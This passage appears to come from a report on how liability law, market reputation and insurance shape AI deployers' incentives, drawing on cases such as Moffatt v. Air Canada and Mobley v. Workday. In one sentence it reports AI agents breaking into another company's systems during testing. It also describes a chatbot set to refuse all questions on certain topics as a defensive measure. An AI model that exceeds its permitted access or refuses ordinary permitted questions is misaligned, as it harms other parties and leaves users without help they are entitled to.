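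They also trace the incentive to take excessive care to how the law calculates damages. A firm that falls just short of the standard often has to pay for the whole accident, including the risk that would have remained if it had met the standard. If a court charged it only for the extra risk its shortfall created, falling just short would cost almost nothing, and uncertainty could then only reduce care. A risk-averse firm has a further reason to spend more, since extra care works like insurance against a large judgment.

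An uncertain duty of care can make up for weak enforcement. If only half of the chatbot's victims sued, a chain that bore its share under strict liability would spend 35. Under negligence, with a standard that could fall anywhere from 49 to 89, it would spend about 65, because each precaution improves its chance of owing nothing. This advantage shrinks as the range widens, as the last row of the table shows.

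Hedging against an unclear rule, as the retailer did when it treated its instalment feature as high-risk, fits this pattern. A large fine can have the same effect as full damages if the regulator doesn't reduce it for small breaches. In the table, the chain's hedge is the difference between 85 and 69, and it disappears once the standard is certain. Whether uncertainty makes deployers stricter or laxer depends on how wide they think the range is, which is an empirical question.

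### Customers can leave, and strangers can't

Suppose the chatbot tells a customer to mix bleach with an acidic cleaner. If the fumes injure him, he can sue, and he and his friends can buy their paint somewhere else. An injured neighbour upstairs who has never shopped at the chain can only sue. Polinsky and Shavell make the same point about a pizza parlour, which would lose business if its pizzas gave customers food poisoning, but probably not if its delivery vehicles hit pedestrians.

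When customers can judge the risk, the market can give a firm the same incentive to take care as liability would. In one of Polinsky and Shavell's examples, a $25 guard on a chainsaw prevents $100 of expected injuries, so buyers will pay $25 more for a saw that has one and the manufacturer will fit it. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010), a survey of the theory, explains that buyers who can see how much care a firm takes subtract the harm they expect from the price they are willing to pay. The firm therefore bears all of the expected harm through its price, even where the law imposes no liability, and its internalised share is 1. A monopolist and a firm in a competitive market choose the same level of care.

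Sales can fall sharply after a product harms customers. Polinsky and Shavell report that the painkiller Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules, and that sales of Odwalla's juices fell by 90% in 1996 after an outbreak of *E. coli* killed one person and made sixty others ill. Tylenol's share recovered to 24% within the year, after its maker introduced tamper-resistant packaging and gave the product away with coupons. These cases were chosen because the losses were large, so they don't show how much firms usually lose. As an example of harm to strangers rather than customers, Polinsky and Shavell cite the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion in the quarter of the spill to $23.6 billion in the next. Revenue for a single quarter also depends on the oil price, so this is more an illustration than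 a test.

Studies of share prices provide stronger evidence. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2011), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, examined British companies that financial regulators had penalised. The regulators announced each case only once, together with the penalty, so the researchers could separate the cost of the penalty from the damage to reputation. The reputational damage was almost nine times the fine, but only where the misconduct had hurt people who dealt with the firm, such as customers and investors. Where it had hurt third parties, the share price if anything rose slightly. The published version of the study (2017) draws the same distinction between the two kinds of harm.

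A firm's reputational loss may be nine times its fine and still be much smaller than the harm it caused. If a firm caused harm of 2,000, paid a fine of 100 and lost 900 in reputation, its share of the harm would be 0.5.

Pollution mostly hurts people who aren't the polluter's customers, and polluters seem to lose little money from damage to their reputations. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke American environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties. Investors were pricing in the fines and clean-up costs, and there was little sign of a further loss from reputation. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) confirmed this result and found the same in more recent data.

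AI often puts people at risk who are not the deployer's customers. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a scoring tool is a customer of neither the employer nor the software vendor, and a chatbot may falsely accuse someone of a crime in reply to another user. The deployer's share of such harm consists mainly of damages and fines, so the chance of a successful claim matters much more than when the victims are customers.

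The line between customers and strangers isn't always sharp. Daughety and Reinganum cite two legal scholars, Goldberg and Zipursky, who raise the case of smokers' families, who breathe the smoke but don't buy the cigarettes. A smoker who cares about them might consider the risk to them when deciding whether to buy. Likewise, a parent who uses the hardware chain's chatbot may care more about a child's safety than her own.

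### Customers who cannot see the risk

The market disciplines a firm only if its customers know something about the risk. Suppose the chain has no legal liability and its customers bear all the harm. Spending 69 on care instead of the minimum of 20 would cost the chain 49 and cut the expected harm to customers from 134 to 50. Customers who could see the difference would be willing to pay up to 84 more in total, so the chain would profit from being careful. If they can't see it, they pay the same either way, and the chain saves 49 by stopping at 20. Customers who understand its incentives will expect it to do so. Together, the chain and its customers are then 35 worse off than if it had spent 69.

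Daughety and Reinganum treat hidden product safety as a version of the *market for lemons*, George Akerlof's account of used cars, in which buyers won't pay for quality they can't check and sellers of good cars withdraw. A firm can escape this problem if it can prove its safety cheaply. The safest firm then has a reason to publish its proof, the next safest follows so that buyers don't mistake it for something worse, and eventually only the least safe stays silent. If proof is expensive, only the safer firms pay for it. Liability also changes what buyers can infer from a price. Without liability, a high price can be a sign of safety because safer products cost more to make. When firms are liable, a safer firm expects fewer claims and may be able to charge less.

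Polinsky and Shavell expect customers to react weakly when losses are small or rare, are hard to trace to the product, appear years later, or are concealed. Many chatbot errors meet at least one of these conditions. A customer who gets a rash weeks after following the chain's advice on wood preservative may blame a plant in the garden. Each conversation is also private, so a thousand customers can receive the same bad answer without learning of one another. The chain could discover the pattern from its logs. But Daughety and Reinganum show that a firm learning of a danger after the sale has no incentive to warn its customers unless it is liable for the harm or for failing to warn.

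Polinsky and Shavell think that customers know most about widely sold products, because journalists and regulators look for faults in them. They therefore argue that product liability often costs more than it is worth for drugs, cars and similar goods, and they note that studies of several such products found no measurable gain in safety from it. They acknowledge that most judges and scholars disagree. For AI, their reasoning suggests that the market alone will do more to discipline a well-known bank than a small firm selling an app that few people have heard of. But this reasoning depends on faults in popular products coming to light, and a chatbot used by millions can make errors that are too varied and too private for the public to learn about them.

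In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) draws a similar distinction for the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. He argues that market pressure adds to liability when accidents hurt a product's buyers, but provides too little discipline for catastrophes that hurt everyone else. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in concluding that insurers should fill the gap, but the distinction follows from the older work on product accidents.

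### What the model leaves out

Unlike the hardware chain, no real deployer knows its curve exactly. It can't tell whether another month of testing would cut the chance of an accident from 5% to 4% or leave it unchanged, and a mistake about the curve can matter as much as a mistake about the share. The model also treats every dollar of care as equally useful. If the 20 the rule requires goes on documents nobody reads, the chain complies but the accident probability remains 10%. Testing may also reveal a fault that only the provider can fix.

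The chain in this example behaves as though one owner made its decisions. In practice, the manager who approves the testing budget may leave before an accident happens, and will put more weight on this year's costs. Trout lists other pressures that push firms away from efficient care, including overconfidence, the hope of a government rescue, and competition that rewards whoever reaches the market first. Others, such as a wish to head off a stricter law, push them towards more care. Victims can also take precautions, such as reading the label on the bleach, and the prospect of full compensation may make them less careful.

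The model also assumes that the chatbot exists. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of a hundred million dollars that builds a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. Even if the utility ran the plant carefully, it might be wrong to build it. With a share of 0.5, the chain expects to pay 85 a year for care and its part of the harm, so it will launch a chatbot that brings in 100. But the full cost, including the harm to everyone else, is 135. More testing would reduce the loss, but even with the best possible care the full cost would be 119, so the chatbot would not be worth running.

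## Do lawsuits push deployers past the legal minimum?

No AI-specific safety rule covers the hardware chain's chatbot, but an injured customer can still sue, because courts apply ordinary accident, sales and discrimination law to whatever tools a business uses.

The broadest of these grounds is negligence. The claimant has to prove that the firm owed her a duty of care, that it was careless and that the carelessness injured her. American courts often compare the cost of a missing precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented, a test Judge Learned Hand set out as a formula in 1947. Under that test, a retailer that went without a $20,000 monitoring tool would be negligent if the tool would have prevented $50,000 of harm.

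Many legal systems restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. *Negligent misrepresentation* is one of the main exceptions, and it fits chatbots well because it covers careless false statements that someone reasonably relied on. Discrimination law covers employers, lenders and landlords. In the United States and Europe, it can apply to a practice that disadvantages a protected group without good reason, even if nobody intended to discriminate. American lawyers call this *disparate impact*.

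*Product liability* makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. It mainly affects providers, but a deployer can count as the manufacturer if it sells the product under its own name. American courts haven't settled whether a chatbot is a product, a question that families have raised in lawsuits over deaths linked to companion chatbots.

### Why obeying the rules isn't a complete defence

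A firm can follow every regulation and still be negligent. Most American courts treat a safety regulation as a minimum, so compliance is evidence of reasonable care but not conclusive. The main exception is a federal rule that displaces state law. For example, makers of some high-risk medical devices are protected from many state-law claims because the Food and Drug Administration approved the device in detail. A shop's chatbot goes through no such approval, so its deployer has no comparable protection.

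Common practice isn't a complete defence either. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges met a gale off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the forecasts that sent other tugs into shelter. No rule required a radio, and few tug owners supplied one. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeal court still found the tugs unseaworthy without radios and held their owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

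Voluntary standards can enter a case in the same way. If a customer sued the hardware chain over the bleach advice, her expert witness could testify that ISO/IEC 42001 calls for risk assessment and monitoring of AI systems, and that careful firms do both. The court doesn't have to accept the standard as the measure of reasonable care, but it may, even though no law requires anyone to follow it. The argument becomes easier as more firms adopt the standard. In the Australian survey, only a third of organisations reported ongoing monitoring, so a claimant there couldn't yet describe it as normal practice. She would have to argue, as in the tug case, that the industry's usual practice fell short of reasonable care.

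This gives firms a reason to exceed the rules, but it also makes written commitments risky. If the chain adopts a policy of reading a sample of chats every week and then stops, the claimant can show the court the policy. Many American courts admit a firm's own rules as evidence, though they usually don't treat a breach as proof of negligence. A lawyer might advise the chain to promise less on paper than its staff do.

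### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known ruling on a deployer's chatbot. It was decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. After his grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to people travelling because a close relative has died. Its chatbot told him that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate by filling in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

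The chatbot's answer was wrong. It linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, where the policy did not allow passengers to claim the discount after travelling. Moffatt relied on the chatbot and bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, a return ticket for C$845.38. An employee had said by telephone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way.

Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November and spent weeks exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

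Air Canada told the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this argument to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the other page, since customers had no reason to know which part of the site was accurate.

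Rivers found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate. Air Canada had given Rivers no information about how the chatbot worked. It also relied on terms in its tariff, the document that sets out its conditions of carriage, but that defence failed because it did not file the relevant part. Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and tribunal fees, for a total of C$812.02.

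The ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* doesn't bind any court, and neither side had a lawyer. The legal scholar Steve Hedley told other academics that it "only rather superficially analyzed" the problem (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman's commentary, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), describes the ruling as a small step from earlier law, which already held firms responsible for automated tools that followed fixed instructions.

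### What C$812 does to an airline's incentives

If the same wrong answer cost 1,000 passengers a year C$650 each, the total harm would be C$650,000. If ten of them pursued a claim as Moffatt did, Air Canada would pay about C$8,000, just over 1% of the harm. Adding C$3,000 of staff time per claim would raise its share to about 6%. In the accident model used for the hardware chain, a firm that bears so small a share of the harm would take no care without a rule.

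Some precautions cost almost nothing. Once Air Canada knew its chatbot had given a wrong answer, correcting it might have taken an employee an afternoon, while leaving it in place would bring more complaints. A complaint was enough to make the airline promise to update the chatbot, a year before the ruling. Testing hundreds of other answers for faults nobody had reported would have cost far more, and claims this small give an airline little reason to do it.

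Publicity may have hurt Air Canada more than the award did. The *Washington Post* covered the case, and companies that had never heard of the tribunal learned that they could be responsible for what their chatbots told customers. Nobody has measured how many of them tested their chatbots as a result.

Under the tribunal's reasoning, a company could also try to limit its liability without improving its chatbot. Air Canada's contract defence failed because the airline didn't file the contract. A better-prepared airline with a clear term on refunds might have won even if its chatbot had given the same wrong answer. Rivers did not rule on whether a warning beside the chat window would have protected the airline.

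### Who answers for a purchased tool?

Air Canada was responsible for a tool on its own website, but when an employer buys software that sorts job applicants, an applicant may not know which company's decision to challenge. *Mobley v. Workday* is the leading American test case on this question. Workday sells human resources software to more than 11,500 organisations, and some of its tools compare or rank applications.

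Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onwards and was rejected every time. One application, sent at 12:55 a.m., was rejected in less than an hour. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

Workday argued that the federal discrimination laws didn't cover it because they apply to employers and employment agencies, not software vendors. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it finds employees for employers. But the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and she held that Workday could be liable as an agent if its customers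 had delegated to it the work of rejecting applicants or advancing them to interview.

At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who don't know it does this. The lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer would fail unless the employer knew what the tool did. In the hypothetical, then, nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be.

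Lin's order restated the settled rule that an employer can't escape liability for discrimination by delegating hiring. A Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 similarly bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. An employer that buys a scoring tool therefore takes on legal risk from a system it usually can't inspect.

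The case has moved slowly since then:

- In May 2025, Lin let applicants aged 40 or over join a nationwide collective action on the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the test at this stage as a low bar.
- In March 2026, she rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, HR Dive (2026) reports. She dismissed some other claims but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them.
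- In June 2026, she let newer claims under California law go ahead, which concern conduct at Workday's headquarters in the state (People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026)).
- On 10 November 2026, Workday asked her to refuse class certification and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

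No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

The November filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), show how hard it is to trace this kind of harm. Workday argues that for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. Employers choose whether to switch the features on. Of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations, Workday says 112 did and nearly 500 did not. It says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from both groups. If Lin breaks up the collective, each applicant would have to sue alone, and few would know whether software had ranked them.

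Workday also argues that each employer's recruiters decide whom to reject. If that defence succeeds, responsibility would move back to the employers, giving them a stronger reason to check how their recruiters use the scores. If it fails, Workday would have a stronger reason to test for bias before selling, and employers might be less careful because Workday would share the risk. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, so most of the pressure on vendors and employers now comes from private lawsuits like this one.

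### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud, and makes the manufacturer liable without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to European Parliament records. A 1985 directive continues to cover older products.

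Under the directive, a manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has one developed, or presents themselves as its maker by putting their own name on it. If the Spanish retailer licenses a chatbot that carries the software company's name, the software company is the manufacturer. But if the retailer calls the chatbot "Marta", adds its own logo and leaves out the software company's name, an injured customer could also claim against the retailer.

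The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence once the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, not explain how the AI system works.

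Defendants have few ways to avoid liability. Complying with the law is a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect. Warnings don't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a contract can't limit the manufacturer's liability to the victim. A manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence for some products.

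The directive would have only a partial effect on a European chain with the hardware chain's figures. In the earlier example, the chain bore about 20% of the harm, and two-thirds of the victims who sued won. If the presumptions raised the success rate to 90%, its share would be 27%, still too low for it to spend more than the $20,000 a year the rule requires. If better odds also raised the proportion of victims who sued, among those who blamed the chatbot, from half to 80%, the share would reach 43% and the chain would spend about $27,000. The directive can't help the 40% of victims who never connect the injury with the chatbot.

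It also covers only some kinds of harm, and only to individuals, so a business can't claim under it.

| Harm | Covered by the directive? | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| A customer breathes toxic fumes after following a chatbot's advice | Possibly, if the advice counts as a software defect | Negligence |
| A user develops a medically recognised psychological illness | Possibly, on the same condition | Negligence |
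| An app irretrievably deletes family photographs | Yes | Contract |
| An app deletes a company's accounts | No | Contract |
| A passenger overpays for a flight | No | Misrepresentation, consumer law |
| A biased tool rejects a job applicant | No | Discrimination law |
| A chatbot reveals someone's private messages | No | Data protection law |

Neither Moffatt nor Mobley could have used it, since one lost money and the other lost chances of a job.

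The first two rows are uncertain because the directive excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. The EU's Court of Justice treated information the same way under the old directive in 2021, when it ruled that an Austrian newspaper wasn't a defective product. The newspaper had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on painful joints for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. A deployer might argue that a chatbot's advice about bleach is the same kind of information. A claimant could reply that the software generated the advice, and that under the directive's recitals a manufacturer remains liable for a product designed so that it can develop unexpected behaviour.

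The Commission had planned a second law for claims based on fault. Its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have covered any damage that national law recognises, including discrimination and financial loss. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. Victims of systems classified as low-risk would have had less help, because the disclosure rule did not cover those systems and the presumption applied only if a court considered the link between fault and output excessively difficult to prove.

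The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026, the European Parliament argued over reviving it after AI agents from OpenAI had broken into another company's systems during testing. Socialist and Green members called for a new liability act, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer would have to pay. The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari answered that the AI Act is already a full rulebook, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the centre-right isn't united. In an interview, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, names the German centre-right member Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

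Kokalari's argument is weaker for systems classified as low-risk, because the AI Act places few duties on their deployers and gives victims no right to damages. People in the EU who seek compensation for financial loss or discrimination caused by such a system still depend on national law, which differs from country to country.

### How contracts move the loss

A court decides who must compensate the victim, but the contract between the deployer and its software vendor, which the vendor usually writes, determines who then bears the cost. A *liability cap* limits what the vendor owes, often to the fees the customer paid in the previous year. In a *disclaimer*, the vendor declines to promise that the output is accurate. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover the other side's losses from certain claims. Most of these contracts are confidential, so there are few reliable figures on how common each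 term is.

Suppose the hardware chain pays its vendor $30,000 a year, with liability capped at one year's fees, and the chatbot causes an accident that costs the chain $2 million in damages. The chain can recover at most $30,000, or 1.5%. Now suppose the vendor could add a safety filter for $10,000 a year that would cut the annual probability of such an accident by two percentage points. Expected harm would fall by $40,000, but the vendor's expected liability would fall by only $600, so it wouldn't add the filter unprompted. The chain would pay the $10,000 if it knew about the filter and expected to bear the full loss. A large customer may be able to negotiate such a deal, but a small shop that clicks "accept" on standard terms can't.

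An unlimited indemnity from the vendor would have the opposite effect. The vendor would add the filter, but the chain would have little reason to read its chat logs. Either side may be the one able to prevent an accident, so neither arrangement gives both the right incentive.

Some vendors offer customers legal protection on certain conditions. Since 2023, Microsoft has promised to defend business customers against copyright lawsuits over the output of its Copilot assistants, provided the customers keep the built-in filters on and don't try to infringe. This gives deployers a reason to keep the filters on, but the promise doesn't cover injuries or bad advice.

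Firms also move losses to their own customers. JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses that an AI agent causes, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The new directive wouldn't prevent this, because it doesn't cover lost money, though it forbids terms that shift liability for personal injury in this way. It also lets a manufacturer waive its right to recover damages from a small software firm whose component it builds into its product. A retailer with an own-brand chatbot built on a start-up's software could therefore end up paying the whole claim.

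### Does liability reduce harm?

Lawsuits over AI are too few and too recent to show whether they make deployers more careful. The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have decades of hospital records and can compare American states that changed their laws at different times.

Most victims of medical negligence do not sue. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio et al., 1991) matched the hospital records of about 30,000 patients treated in New York in 1984 with malpractice claims. Reviewers judged that negligence had injured 280 of the patients. Eight of those 280 had filed a claim, and the weighted rate was about 1.5%. Most of the claims came from patients whose treatment the reviewers did not consider negligent.

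Doctors respond to the threat of lawsuits, but patients seem to gain little from the response. Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, studied elderly Americans treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. Laws that directly reduced doctors' liability cut hospital spending by 5% to 9% without a substantial effect on deaths or complications. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used a rule that stops active-duty soldiers from suing over negligent care in military hospitals, though their families can. Spending on hospital stays was about 5% lower when patients could not sue, and those patients did no worse on the outcomes measured.

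*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies and found that greater liability was not associated with better care. But *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable hospital injuries gradually rose in five states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005, compared with states that had no new cap.

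The legal standard doctors are held to may influence them more than how much they stand to lose. American courts once judged doctors by local customs, but many states later switched to a national standard. Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, found that the switch closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a state's use of various treatments and the national rate. Doctors knew what the new standard was, but AI deployers have no settled practice to copy, so the same legal pressure could produce a less consistent response.

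For products, the evidence is thinner. Polinsky and Shavell, as noted earlier, found no measurable safety gain from liability in studies of several widely sold products. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) examined a 1994 law that ended manufacturers' liability for most small aircraft more than 18 years old. The probability of an accident fell by about 13.6% for the exempted aircraft, apparently because owners who could no longer sue flew less at night and took more precautions. The study provides little evidence about how manufacturers design new aircraft, since the law only affected aircraft they had already built.

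Texas's bonding rule for oil drillers is evidence on the other side, as blowouts and water violations fell once small drillers had to guarantee payment. Before the rule, those drillers had almost nothing to lose, whereas the doctors in most malpractice studies already faced liability, licensing boards and professional scrutiny when the law changed slightly. A small company with a chatbot classified as low-risk and no regulator checking it is more like the drillers. Liability would probably change its behaviour more than a hospital's, provided it had assets to lose and its victims could trace the harm to it.

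### Lawyers instead of safer systems

Critics object that firms respond to the threat of lawsuits by drafting legal language. In light of *Moffatt*, Business Law Today, an American Bar Association publication, advises companies that use AI to adopt internal policies, warn consumers of the system's limits, and train the system to be accurate. A warning takes only a few lines of text, while accuracy takes continuing work, so a company that thinks the warning is enough will stop there.

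A company can sometimes fix a legal problem with its online terms cheaply, without changing its product. Bot Mutiny reports that a federal judge refused to send a dispute over subscription renewals for xAI's Grok chatbot to private arbitration because the notice of the terms on the sign-up page was not conspicuous enough. A company in that position can respond by making the notice larger.

A firm can also protect itself by keeping fewer records. Under the new EU directive, a court presumes a defect if the defendant withholds relevant evidence that it has, or if the product lacks logs that the law requires. The AI Act doesn't require logs for a chatbot classified as low-risk. A retailer that keeps every conversation may have to hand over one that led to a customer's injury, and it could avoid this by keeping none. But it would then lose its best evidence that the chatbot gave good advice,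 and the court might find the case too hard to prove and lower the claimant's burden, so a cautious lawyer could reasonably advise either course.

Some precautions resemble defensive medicine, in which doctors order unnecessary scans to protect themselves from lawsuits. For example, a retailer might set its chatbot to refuse every question about latex and nickel. Such refusals make the firm look careful and, like unnecessary scans, don't appear in any count of injuries.

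The objection is strongest for small financial losses, where a disclaimer may be valid and few victims sue. It is much weaker for physical injury in Europe, where neither a warning nor a contract will protect a manufacturer whose product was defective. A firm facing that kind of claim has to make the system safer, restrict what it does, withdraw it, or pay. Many firms would rather pay an insurer a fixed sum in advance.

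## Do insurers make deployers safer?

An insurer that pays for a deployer's accidents wants fewer of them, and it has several ways to press the deployer to take more care. But an insured deployer loses less from each accident, so it may take less care, an effect economists call *moral hazard*. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's pressure outweighs this effect.

### From the application to the claim

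If the hardware chain applies for liability insurance that covers its chatbot, the insurer can ask what the chatbot does, who reads its logs and how quickly staff could switch it off. The questions alone may help, since a chain with no list of its AI tools has to make one before it can answer. Andrews, in *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, quotes Panos Leledakis, an industry member, as saying that insurers have begun to consider whether a company has a policy on AI use, how it controls access to data, and whether it trains staff to recognise misuse. He could not confirm that any of this yet decides who gets cover.

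The insurer can then refuse to cover the chatbot, or cover it only if the chain takes certain precautions, such as sending every question about mixing chemicals to a person. It can charge less if the chain's precautions are good, and check during the year whether the chain keeps them up. The insurer can do some of this checking without the chain's cooperation. In September 2026 the firm KYND launched a tool that detects AI on companies' websites for cyber insurers, according to Beinsure's *KYND launches AI detection tool for cyber insurance underwriting* (2026). Such a scan can show that the chain has a chatbot, but not whether the chatbot gives safe advice.

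After an accident, the insurer investigates. It can refuse to pay if the deployer broke the policy's conditions, and it can use what it learns to warn its other customers.

### Why cover can make things worse

The accident model shows how much this pressure has to achieve. In the earlier example, the chain bore 50% of the expected harm, 20% through damages and 30% through lost sales. It spent $35,000 a year on care when the rule required $20,000, and it had a 5% chance of an accident each year. Few victims sue and win, so an accident that does $2 million of harm costs the chain an average of $400,000 in damages.

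Now suppose an insurer covers the damages for a flat premium of $20,000 a year, the expected payout at that level of care. Only the lost sales still depend on the chain's precautions. With a share of 0.3, the chain would choose to spend about $9,000, which is below the legal minimum, so it spends the minimum and the accident probability rises to 6.7%. The insurer's expected payout rises to nearly $27,000. If the insurer raises the premium to match, the chain pays more, but testing still doesn't lower its premium.

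A copayment, which leaves the policyholder with part of each loss, reverses some of the drop in care that insurance causes. If the chain pays half of any damages itself, it spends about $23,500 on care. If the insurer could observe the chain's care exactly and cut the premium by whatever each precaution saved, the chain would go back to spending $35,000, as it did without insurance.

An insurer can make the chain safer than it was without cover only by supplying something the chain lacks, such as knowledge. An insurer with hundreds of retail customers may have learned from other shops' claims that a particular filter costs $2,000 a year and cuts the risk from 5% to 4%. The filter would save the insurer $4,000 a year in expected damages, so it could offer a discount larger than the filter's cost, and both sides would gain. An insurer can also correct a manager who thinks accidents are rarer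 than they are. Insurers have a harder time improving safety at a firm with too few assets to pay for its accidents, because such a firm has little reason to buy cover unless someone requires it to.

### Silent cover and the new exclusions

Most American businesses that are insured against AI accidents did not ask for that cover. Their policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so the insurer may have to pay for a loss it never considered. This is called *silent cover*, and its pricing is close to the flat premium in the example. The think tank CSIS quotes a finding by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks (*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, 2026). A retailer that tests its chatbot for weeks therefore pays no less than one that never tests it.

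Insurers are now ending silent cover, mostly by excluding AI. The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard wording that most American general liability policies rely on. In July 2025 it published exclusions for generative AI, which insurers could attach to policies from January 2026. Carrier Management (2026) gives Verisk's description of the three main forms.

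| Form | What it removes, if the loss arises from generative AI | A loss the hardware chain might have to pay itself |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A customer breathes toxic fumes after following the chatbot's advice |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | An AI-written advertisement libels a competitor |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under the cover for products sold and work completed | A customer burns her hands at home after following AI-written instructions for a paint stripper |

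The exclusion's wording is broad. CG 40 47 defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). The chain's licensed chatbot fits that definition. An older chatbot that only picks from answers written by staff might not, so the exclusion could give some firms a reason to go back to one. According to *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* by Big I, an American association of insurance agents, the definitions in insurers' filings don't distinguish a firm's own tools from services it buys.

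The link between the AI and the loss can also be slight. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a building contractor that uses AI for only one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply.

General liability policies pay for injuries and damage, so none of these forms would have affected a claim like Jake Moffatt's over an air fare. Cover for bad advice that costs a customer money usually comes from professional liability insurance, where some exclusions are broader. The insurer W.R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for professional, directors' and fiduciary liability policies that removes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, by the American law firm Fenwick, finds similar language in employment practices policies, which an employer would rely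 on if a rejected applicant sued over a biased scoring tool. Fenwick considers cyber insurance the most stable source of cover for now, though it mainly pays for attacks and data breaches.

The number of policies with these exclusions is unknown. Joe Lam, a Verisk vice-president who helped write the standard forms, told Claims Journal, in an article that Carrier Management republished in July, that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Only the regulatory filings can be counted. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. An insurer that files one form in 49 states and the District of Columbia creates 50 records, so the number of insurers is far smaller. CSIS puts that number at more than 60 in 2026 and cites a news report that state regulators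 approved over 80% of the requests.

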